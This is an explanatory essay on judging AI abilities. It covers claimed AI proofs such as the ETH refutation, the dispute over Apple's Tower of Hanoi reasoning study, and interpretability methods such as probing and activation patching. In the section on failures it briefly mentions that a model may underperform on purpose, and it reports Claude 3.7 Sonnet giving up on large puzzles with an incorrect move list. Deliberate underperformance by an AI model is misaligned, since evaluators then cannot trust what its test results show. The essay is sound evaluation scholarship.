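The easiest way to explain away a success is to say that the answer was in the training data. This was plausible for the Erdős problems, because a forgotten paper can contain the answer to an obscure question. It is implausible for ETH. A published refutation would have undermined the assumption behind hundreds of papers and made its author famous.

An unpublished solution would be harder to trace, because outsiders cannot search a company's training data or its users' conversations. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies'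 tools on discoveries they have not yet announced. But for the ETH result to have come from an unpublished solution, someone would have to have refuted the hypothesis, let the solution reach two rival companies, and kept quiet when both announced it. A model might still have picked up part of the idea from unpublished work, but that is a much weaker claim than that it copied the answer.

The person who wrote the prompt could also have supplied an idea. Anthropic's statement does not include the prompt, and even a prompt with no mathematics in it can contain a hint, such as an instruction to look for a refutation. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests that people made limited progress on Erdős's unit distance conjecture because they believed it was true. OpenAI released the prompt for another of its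 proofs, as Scientific American noted, so outsiders can check it for hints. However, nobody knew how to solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, so a prompter could have pointed the model in a good direction but could not have told it the answer.

Mazor and Pass say, in a statement Cook quotes, that the main ideas behind the constructions in their elementary proof were their own. They used OpenAI's Astra extensively to study the problem and explore possible constructions, and it also helped them turn sketches into formal arguments and write the paper. They had an advantage over Anthropic's model because they already knew that ETH was false.

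In Anthropic's case the model found the algorithm and people helped present it, whereas Mazor and Pass had the main ideas and a model helped develop them. The proofs don't show who had the ideas, so readers depend on what each party reports. Anthropic has a commercial interest in reporting that its model needed no help, while academics usually want credit for their ideas. A person may also have chosen the problem, even for a run with "no human input".

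### Could it have been luck or brute search?

Given enough attempts, even a poor method will sometimes succeed. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to obtain its Navier–Stokes result. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 63%. Companies may also announce their successes and say little about their failures. OpenAI released 712 papers on a single day in October, according to Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), but readers can infer little from that number without knowing how many problems the models attempted.

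Counting successes and failures on a list of problems fixed in advance would avoid this difficulty. Even without such a count, repeated success on the same problem is evidence against luck. Two companies' models refuted ETH on the same day, but they had probably learned from much the same literature, so their successes were not fully independent. After OpenAI's model refuted the unit distance conjecture, Anthropic's Claude Mythos reportedly did so too, often by a different route, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. By then people knew the conjecture was false, which would have helped anyone choosing what to ask the model.

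Luck may still affect how *reliably* a system succeeds. If it takes 10,000 agents to solve a problem, the capability belongs to the group with its computing budget, and a single agent may hardly have it.

Brute search means going through the possibilities without any idea of which are promising. A rough calculation rules it out for the ETH proof. If writing out one attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a run of 14 million tokens has room for 1,400 attempts. Even if Anthropic had secretly made 10,000 such runs, the total would be 14 million attempts, or about 2²⁴. That is enough to try every combination of only 24 yes-or-no choices, and even Mazor and Pass's elementary version of the proof, at 18 pages, involves far more. The model also could not have found the proof by timing candidate algorithms on sample puzzles, if its algorithm resembles OpenAI's, because on every puzzle small enough to run, such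 an algorithm would do nothing but exhaustive search.

This leaves *guided* search, in which the model tries an approach, judges whether it is promising, and then continues or gives up. Mathematicians work this way too, so calling the process "search" does not diminish it. The important part is how the model judged each approach, which the finished proof does not show.

Brute search is a better explanation for some counterexamples, since a computer can sometimes find one by checking a long list of candidates. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a claim about every possible algorithm. An algorithm that violates it is also a counterexample, but nobody could have found it by working through a list.

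Search would explain much more if an AI broke a record for elliptic curves. These are equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and mathematicians study their solutions in whole numbers and fractions. A curve's *rank* is, roughly, how many independent solutions are needed to generate the rest. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. In 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun set the record with the help of a computer search, finding a curve of rank at least 29. If an AI beat that record by running their kind of search for longer, the new curve would be a real result but weak evidence that the AI had mathematical insight, because the same search might have found the curve anyway.

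### Is it only recombination?

Another explanation is that the models combine techniques people have already invented, and there is good evidence for this in some cases. The unit distance refutation used existing tools, though apparently no one had applied them to that problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Scientific American described another AI proof as a combination of methods people had already tried, pushed slightly further. It also quoted the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects more supposedly hard problems to have easy solutions, since experts may avoid a problem once it has a reputation for difficulty.

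An 18-page elementary proof exists, which suggests that refuting ETH may have required only the right combination of known methods. If so, the refutation took less invention than the problem's 27-year history implies. But it is no more likely to be a copy, because finding the right combination is most of the work in much of mathematics. At the most basic level, every proof in Lean combines a small set of rules.

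The claim that models only recombine is a real objection only if it predicts something they will not do. One version predicts that they will never produce a construction without a recognisable precursor. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October, is evidence against this. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. Someone who replies that this must be recombination at some deeper level is no longer predicting anything, and invites the complaint that sceptics raise the standard whenever a system meets it.

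### What remains undecided

It is settled that, with enough computing power, AI systems can solve open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Copying cannot explain these solutions. Luck and blind search cannot explain the ETH result either, and a prompter could have contributed only part of it.

Several questions about how the model found the proof are still open, because different processes could produce the same correct proof. The model may choose an approach because it understands why it should work, or it may try many and keep whatever passes a check. It may use one general method for most problems or a different collection of techniques for each. It may also work in a way that has no close counterpart in human mathematics.

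Asking the model about its algorithm's limits could narrow the possibilities. Computational Complexity points out that the new algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A model that understood its own algorithm should be able to explain this limit without having read about it, and suggest what would have to change to overcome it. A good explanation would be evidence that the model understands the algorithm now, but it wouldn't show whether the model used that understanding to find the algorithm or worked out the explanation afterwards from the finished proof.

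## When failure gives the false impression

A failure can mislead as easily as a success, because a system that has an ability may still fail a test of it. In June 2025, sixteen months before AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers at Apple reported that leading models could not reliably move a stack of eight disks from one peg to another. Some commentators took this as proof that such models cannot reason.

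### Competence and performance

A student who fails to multiply 47 by 38 in her head may succeed with pen and paper. She knew how to multiply all along, but the first test also required her to hold several numbers in memory. Her performance improved while her competence stayed the same. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They complain that AI researchers are quick to suspect that a model has succeeded without competence, as a student does by cheating, but slow to suspect that it has failed despite being competent, as a student might when she panics.

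A model may fail a test because the test requires some skill besides the one it is meant to measure. In an experiment that Millière and Rathkopf describe, Hu and Frank asked language models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence. Such questions require more than sensitivity to grammar, and the models often did worse on them than when the researchers simply compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Similarly, Van Duijn and colleagues note that in tests about other people's beliefs, a model that cannot answer in the required format may still give the right ending a higher probability.

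Poor instructions can also hide an ability. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people got instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models matched or outperformed the people.

Some failures come from too little computation. An experimental model called Huginn-0125 can repeat part of its internal computation as often as researchers choose. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". With the same question and the same weights, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

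Low motivation can also make people and animals fail at things they can do. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror may still ignore a mark on its face because it doesn't care about the mark. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people do on a set of visual puzzles, warns that different pay or time pressure might have changed the average score. A model may also underperform on purpose.

Sometimes the test is flawed. If the answer key gives 86 as the sum of 47 and 38, a program that adds correctly will lose the mark. If a question has no solution, every system fails it, so the failure has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and is no evidence about any system's ability.

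*Elicitation* is the search for conditions in which a model performs best. Evaluators may reword the prompt, add examples, allow more time, provide tools or train the model a little further. It is hard to decide how much help is fair. Language models could solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count positions, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Both sides accepted the scores but disagreed about whether counting was part of reasoning by analogy or an extra demand. Apple's study led to the same kind of dispute.

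### Four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems whose difficulty they could control and whose answers the models were unlikely to have memorised. They had noticed that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better. The models may have seen the 2024 questions in training. The researchers therefore chose four puzzles:

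- In Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, must move from the first of three pegs to the third. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row with one empty space between them. They must swap sides by sliding into the space or jumping over one checker of the other colour, without ever moving backwards.
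- In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order by moving only the top block of a stack.

The researchers made a puzzle harder by adding pieces while keeping the rules the same. In Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed. Before the largest of *n* disks can move, the other *n* − 1 must go to the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move again to sit on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes twice as many moves as the one for *n* − 1 disks, plus one. That works out to 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

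The models had to write out every move, and software checked each one. A single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure. The main comparison was between *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer, and otherwise similar models that answer more directly. It set Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode against the same model without it, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

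On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote much less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero, and in Tower of Hanoi the drop began at seven or eight disks.

The written working showed a similar pattern. On easy puzzles, the reasoning model often found the right solution early, then went on to try wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it found the solution only after several wrong attempts, and on hard ones it never did. The amount of working grew with the size of the puzzle until accuracy was about to collapse, then shrank, although the models had plenty of tokens left.

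In a further experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than inventing one, but accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Was the answer too long to write?

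The best-known objection is that the models ran out of tokens. The table below uses an estimate of ten tokens per move from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). The last column uses an assumed error rate of 1% per move, whatever the size of the puzzle.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
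| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | about 1 in 29,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could have listed the moves for 13 disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed all sizes above 12. But the limit cannot explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list takes 2,550 tokens. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within about the first hundred moves, long before a model could have run short of tokens.

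Small slips are a better explanation, because a single one ruins an attempt. As the last column shows, a model that got 1% of its moves wrong at every size would still seem to collapse at around eight disks. On average, its first slip would come at about move 100, which is roughly what happened with ten disks. However, a constant error rate does not fit all the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's moves became less reliable as the puzzle grew. It solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, whereas a 1% error rate would have spoiled more than a quarter of its attempts. With 12 disks, it went wrong before move 50.

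The model may have failed on the largest puzzles partly because it stopped working them out. Lawrence Chan of METR repeated part of the experiment and reports in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) that, with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand. It then gave the correct algorithm and a wrong list of moves, with no working. This would explain why the models wrote less on the largest puzzles. It also makes those attempts poor evidence of what the model could do if it tried, though it doesn't explain the failures at seven and eight disks.

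Chan similarly argues that the algorithm did not help because the models already knew how to solve Tower of Hanoi and had trouble only with carrying out hundreds of steps. Shojaee and colleagues answer that supplying an algorithm did not help with Checker Jumping either, which is less familiar. But that algorithm was a trial-and-error search that tries each possible move and backs up when stuck. A model following it would still have had to do the searching, so this result is weak evidence about whether models can follow a recipe that specifies every move.

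### An impossible puzzle and a joke

The objection to River Crossing is that some of the puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle can be solved for up to five pairs of actors and agents, but not for six or more. As first described, the tests included six or more pairs with a three-person boat, and the software counted every attempt at these as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They point out that most of their models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

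Most people met these criticisms in Lawsen's paper, which spread quickly online. Claude Opus wrote most of it. The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called the paper a joke filled with errors, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen calling it "obvious satire". For example, the paper gave a figure of five tokens per move but calculated with ten. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had welcomed Apple's results, drew attention to the joke. Marcus's *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* maintained that Apple's conclusions still looked basically correct. The paper's origin discredits it as an authority, but anyone can check the arithmetic showing that six pairs cannot cross in the boat.

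Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of asking for the moves. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded. This shows that they could state the method, but it is weak evidence that they could have worked it out, because the program is a standard exercise that they had probably seen many times in training. Shojaee and colleagues make this point to explain why they did not let the models use code. They compare allowing code to letting a student use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands.

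Chan replies that people could not write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and would sensibly write a program instead. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, answers that we can rightly expect machines to do things we can't, as calculators do. His standard is fair for the performance claim that a model can reliably carry out long calculations, which Apple's results refute for the models tested, whatever caused the errors. But failing to meet it is poor evidence against the process claim that a model reasons, because people who do reason would fail the same test.

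### What the replication found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. In Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, which confirms that the length of the answer was not the whole problem. Slips could still have accumulated, since the model had to get 255 moves right in a row.

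In another test, two copies of the model took turns. The pair did worse and began to struggle at four disks. It usually made no illegal moves, but it moved disks back and forth indefinitely and never reached the goal. Slips cannot explain this failure, because the moves were legal but followed no workable plan.

The River Crossing result did not hold up in tests that used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which the models Apple tested were already failing. It also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, but that version is easy despite its size. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over, after 197 crossings. Nobody is ever separated from their agent, so there is nothing to plan. The model did worst with four and five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences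 work and no such routine is available. The number of pairs was therefore a bad measure of difficulty, and the failures at six pairs and the success at 100 reveal little about reasoning.

Chan found that models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when he called it by a familiar name, such as "missionaries and cannibals". He suspects that the name let them recall a solution from training, because they sometimes gave the right answer even though their written working had not reached it. Success after rewording normally means that the first wording was hiding an ability, but elicitation can also create a false success.

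Later models still have a limit on puzzles of this kind. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a group of models that included GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi. It reports that performance collapsed sharply once a solution became longer than a model could keep track of. Any system that makes occasional mistakes will have such a limit, so finding one does not show that the system cannot reason. By late 2026 AI models had solved many problems that nobody had solved before, though in June 2025 Marcus had quoted with approval an engineer's remark that language models are "decent solvers of already solved problems".

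### When failure is good evidence

By Bayes' rule, failing a test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model with the ability would probably have passed. Suppose a test is so awkward that a model with the ability would fail it 90% of the time, and a model without it 95%. An examiner who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had the ability should lower that estimate only to 49% after a failure.

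To check whether a model fails a test for reasons other than lacking the ability, an examiner can use a control task that makes the same other demands but does not require that ability. For the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks, the control might be to copy out a list of 255 moves. A model that can't do this would fail the puzzle however well it planned. If it copies the list perfectly but makes mistakes when it has to work out the moves, the length of the answer does not explain the failure. The examiner should also confirm that the puzzle has a solution, read some of the failed answers to see whether the model attempted a solution, and give it clear instructions, examples and enough time.

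The kind of error also matters. *LEAD* (2026) describes experiments on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in which the prompt contains the best strategy and the model writes down the new position after every move. Researchers can then see whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right one and recorded the position wrongly. Repeated wrong choices from correctly recorded positions are much better evidence that the model cannot follow the strategy than a single copying error at move 90.

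The table program's failure on 100 + 1 passes all these checks. The question has an answer, and the carrying program prints it using the same keyboard and screen. The table program can display three-digit numbers, since it prints 101 for 50 + 51. It fails on 100 + 2 and 250 + 3 in the same way, and rewording the question or waiting longer makes no difference.

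## How researchers find the mechanism inside a network

The fourth premise of the argument for inspection is that looking inside a system would show whether a capability is real or only apparent. This is easy for the two adding programs but much harder for a neural network, which contains only unlabelled numbers. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what those numbers do. They have explained a few small networks almost completely and parts of some large ones.

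### Three grades of evidence

Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate their three levels of evidence with a version of the moved-object test of beliefs. While Maxi is out, someone moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one, and the model has to say where he will look for it.

- **Behaviour.** The model answers "blue". It may have kept track of what Maxi believes or merely recognised the story.
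- **Readable information.** Researchers find that they can tell from the activations where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. The network therefore encodes the distinction that the test depends on, though it may not use it.
- **Information in use.** Researchers change the internal record of Maxi's belief from blue to green and leave the text of the story alone. If the model now answers "green", that record was probably helping to produce its answer.

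The third result is the most informative because the rival explanations do not predict it. Reciting a familiar story would not explain why a model changes its answer to match an altered belief. Van Duijn and colleagues find much behavioural evidence for this ability but little evidence at the other two levels.

### Probing, removal and copying

The main methods are easiest to follow on an imaginary network small enough to describe completely. Suppose it adds two numbers below 100, and an examiner wants to know whether it carries. Part of the calculation passes through three units, each of which produces one activation:

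- Unit A is 1 when the last digits total ten or more, and 0 otherwise. A later step adds ten to the answer when A is 1.
- Unit B follows the same rule as A, but nothing later in the network reads it.
- Unit C is always 1, and the final step multiplies the answer by it.

The examiner knows none of this and sees only three columns of numbers.

The examiner starts with *probing*. She runs 1,000 sums, records the activations and labels each sum according to whether it needs a carry. She then fits a probe, like those used on the orbit-predicting networks, to predict the label from one unit's activation. She fits it on 800 of the sums and tests it on the other 200. The probe works perfectly on A and B. On C it does no better than a fixed guess, because the activation never changes. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one with access to the digits could learn to compute the carry itself.

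The examiner next removes units one at a time, which researchers call *ablation*. The examiner sets one unit to 0 and runs 47 + 38 again. The network prints 75 without A, still prints 85 without B, and prints 0 without C. It evidently needs A and C but not B.

The third method is *copying*, or activation patching. The examiner runs 47 + 38 and saves the activations. The examiner then runs 41 + 32, which needs no carry and normally gives 73, but overwrites one unit with its value from the first run. Copying unit A changes the answer to 83, while copying B or C leaves it at 73.

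| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read the carry from it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| 47 + 38 with the unit removed | 75 | 85 | 0 |
| 41 + 32 with the unit copied from 47 + 38 | 83 | 73 | 73 |

The network cannot work without unit C, but C holds no information about any particular sum. If researchers had only removed units, C would have looked as important as A. Copying also tests a more precise prediction, that if A holds the carry, the second answer should be too large by exactly ten. Other kinds of damage would be unlikely to produce that error.

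In a real network, the information is usually spread over many activations, so researchers probe, remove and copy combinations of them. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Probing, removing and copying can each give a wrong answer, but together they have produced some detailed explanations. The best known concerns arithmetic on a clock.

### A network that learned clock arithmetic

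Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock because clock hours go up to a limit and then start again. Adding numbers this way is called *modular addition*. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that had learned modular addition for a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, where 100 + 50 is 37.

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers on such a clock and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as a lookup table of the training pairs would. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

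Power and colleagues had reported late jumps of this kind in 2022 and called them *grokking*, after a word for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a researcher noticed the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

Success on the unseen pairs showed that the network was no longer relying on a table of the training pairs, but not what it was doing instead. Nanda and colleagues examined its weights and activations and found that it turned the numbers into angles and added the angles. On a clock with only seven hours, the method would work out 5 + 4 as follows.

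1. Turn each number into an angle. One hour is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 5 becomes 257.1 degrees and 4 becomes 205.7. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. Combine these to get the sine and cosine of the two angles added together, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

   sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

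The total here is 462.9 degrees, which is once round the clock plus 102.9 degrees.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total. The answer 2 has an angle of 102.9 degrees, so its gap is zero and it scores 1. The answers 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90.

The network chooses the highest score, which is 2, and 9 on a seven-hour clock is indeed 2.

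With 113 hours, one hour is only 3.2 degrees, and the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost a tie. The network avoided this by doing the calculation at five different speeds. Moving one hour forward turned the angle by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 3.2 degrees. Its score for an answer *c* to *a* + *b* was approximately

score of *c* = sum over the five values of *k* of *α*ₖ × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

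where *α*ₖ is the weight given to speed *k*. An answer that almost ties at one speed does worse at others. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

The evidence for this account covers both of the higher grades. The formula, with only five adjustable weights, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five speeds made the network's error much larger, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed the predicted pattern, and replacing their activations with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas had no effect on accuracy. If the network had been getting its answers some other way, these replacements should have ruined them.

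Once they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at earlier stages of training. At each stage, they removed the five speeds from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on the *training* pairs. For the first 1,400 passes the final mechanism played no part, and the network was memorising. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing the speeds hurt the results more and more, so the network was coming to depend on trigonometry even for pairs it had already memorised. With the speeds left in, its results hardly changed during this time. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped.

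The memorised answers faded because the training included *weight decay*, which steadily pushes weights towards smaller values, and the trigonometric method needs less total weight than memorising does. Networks trained without weight decay or something similar never got beyond memorising.

An examiner who tested the network after 9,000 passes would have seen perfect answers on the training pairs and poor ones on the rest, and would reasonably have called it a lookup table, even though most of a general method was already in place. For the finished network, the researchers could test all 12,769 pairs, so they learned less from inspection about which pairs it could handle. Inspection did explain why the network succeeded on pairs outside its training data, and it showed where the ability stops. The mechanism works entirely on a circle with 113 positions, so no part of it could produce 150,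 the ordinary sum of 100 and 50.

An explanation of one network may not fit another that does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that researchers who changed the training settings got networks that did modular addition with different circuits. The paper argues that these circuits are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If so, whether two networks work the same way depends on how detailed the description is.

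Researchers can also miss a simple mechanism by looking for the wrong pattern. Networks that multiply on a clock seemed to use every possible speed at once, and earlier studies suggested that their method was fundamentally different and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the mathematical tool used in the analysis, which suits addition but not multiplication. Multiplying becomes adding if each number is written as a power of some fixed number. On a seven-hour clock, 2 is 3² and 5 is 3⁵. Adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁷, which is 3 on that clock, as is 2 × 5 = 10. Analysing the network in terms of these powers showed that it was again adding on a circle and that its neurons fell into clear groups.

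### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

The clock network only did addition. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial language models.

A single neuron in a large model often seems to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's internal computation using units called *features*, most of which respond to one recognisable thing. Beckmann and Queloz, who use such findings to distinguish tiers of understanding, describe a feature in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to its names and descriptions in several languages. When researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the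 bridge. The feature could therefore affect what the model wrote as well as respond to what it read.

The Anthropic team traced which features contributed to the model's answer to 36 + 59 and found two main parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92 by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

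The team then tested this account by suppressing the feature for "ends in 6", which disrupted the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, still in the nineties but with the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the claim that there are two separate paths, but they do not show that anyone could predict exactly what the model would do when one was damaged, as the examiner could with unit A.

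When asked how it got 95, the model gave the school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers traced how it reached 95 in that conversation too and found the same two paths. They think the model learned to describe addition from descriptions in its training text, while training separately shaped how it adds. This single case does not settle whether models have any access to their own workings. Researchers have since tested that question by planting concepts in a model's activations.

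The model therefore does not add by carrying, as far as anyone can see, although much of its behaviour, including its own explanation, suggested that it did. It appears to have memorised the sums of single digits, as people do, but it combines them with a separate estimate, so "it looks the answer up" is only partly right.

Test scores could not have shown whether the model was calculating or recalling stored answers, because a large language model has ample room to store all 10,000 sums. Better evidence came from text in which nobody had asked the model to add. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in lists of academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of that volume is 1959 + 36, or 1995, which the model predicted. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature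 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A stored list of sums in the form "36 + 59 =" would not explain this, because the reference contains no such sum.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how orderly the method is. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied arithmetic in other language models, called what they found a "bag of heuristics". Many narrow rules each boost answers in a certain range or with a certain remainder, and the model gives the right answer because enough of the rules boost it. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku broadly fit this description, and almost none of them represented the complete answer until the last few layers. Such rules can produce the right answer to every sum in the range the model was trained on, but unlike a carrying procedure, they don't guarantee right answers for longer numbers.

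*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* gives a tidier account, in which language models place numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the clock network's method. The helix is a spiral that goes round in circles while rising with the size of the number. The two accounts overlap, since a circle that repeats every ten numbers can represent the last digit and the height of the spiral can represent the rough size. But the helix doesn't account for some of the features that the Anthropic team found to matter, such as those for sums beginning with certain digits, because they don't repeat at regular intervals.

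### A board inside the Othello network

In Othello, players capture each other's discs on a 64-square board by trapping them in a line. Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of the squares played in many games, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The network learned to propose legal moves almost every time, but this did not show whether it was keeping track of the board or had found statistical patterns in the lists.

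Van Duijn and colleagues report that probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations. When Li's team flipped a disc in those activations, the network tended to choose moves that were legal on the altered board, although the list of moves it had received was unchanged. This is a clear case of the third grade of evidence, because a network that relied only on patterns in the lists would have had no internal board to edit.

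At first only fairly complicated probes worked well, so researchers suspected that the probes were computing part of the answer themselves instead of reading it from the network. Neel Nanda, who had led the study of clock arithmetic, and two colleagues then found that simple probes worked well when used to identify whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. As with multiplication on the clock, the information was easier to read once researchers described it the way the network represented it.

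In 2024, researchers who examined single neurons reported that the network worked out the board from many local rules. One such rule might flip a disc whenever a certain square had just been played and a few particular neighbours were occupied. Vafa and colleagues also found that their Othello networks did not fully grasp the position, often reconstructing wrong boards that had the right legal moves. Both results are compatible with Li's interventions, because a network can represent a usable board, with some parts more reliable than others, without having learned one rule of capture that it applies everywhere. But a network that relies on local rules may fail to generalise to positions where none of them applies, even if it scores almost perfectly on ordinary games.

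### How much of this works on the largest models

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, finds that most detailed circuit analyses still concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. It describes a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, and explaining reasoning or planning in today's leading models.

Copying activations gives strong evidence but can take a lot of computation. Testing a million features one at a time takes a million runs for a single pair of prompts. Faster methods estimate the effect of each change without making it, and their results are more approximate. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) adds that in models with more than 70 billion weights, a single word of output may depend on many parts across many layers, and that nobody yet knows how reliable or complete automated searches for circuits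 are at the largest scale. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) removes some of the labour by using language models to label features, a slow job that people did by hand when they traced answers such as 95.

Premise 4 is therefore well supported for narrow claims, such as whether a model carries when it adds two short numbers. In that case, it was obvious which activations ought to differ. The premise is less well supported for claims about how a model found a long proof. To test those, a researcher would first have to say which activations ought to differ if the model understood why an approach would work, and which if it were trying approaches one after another.

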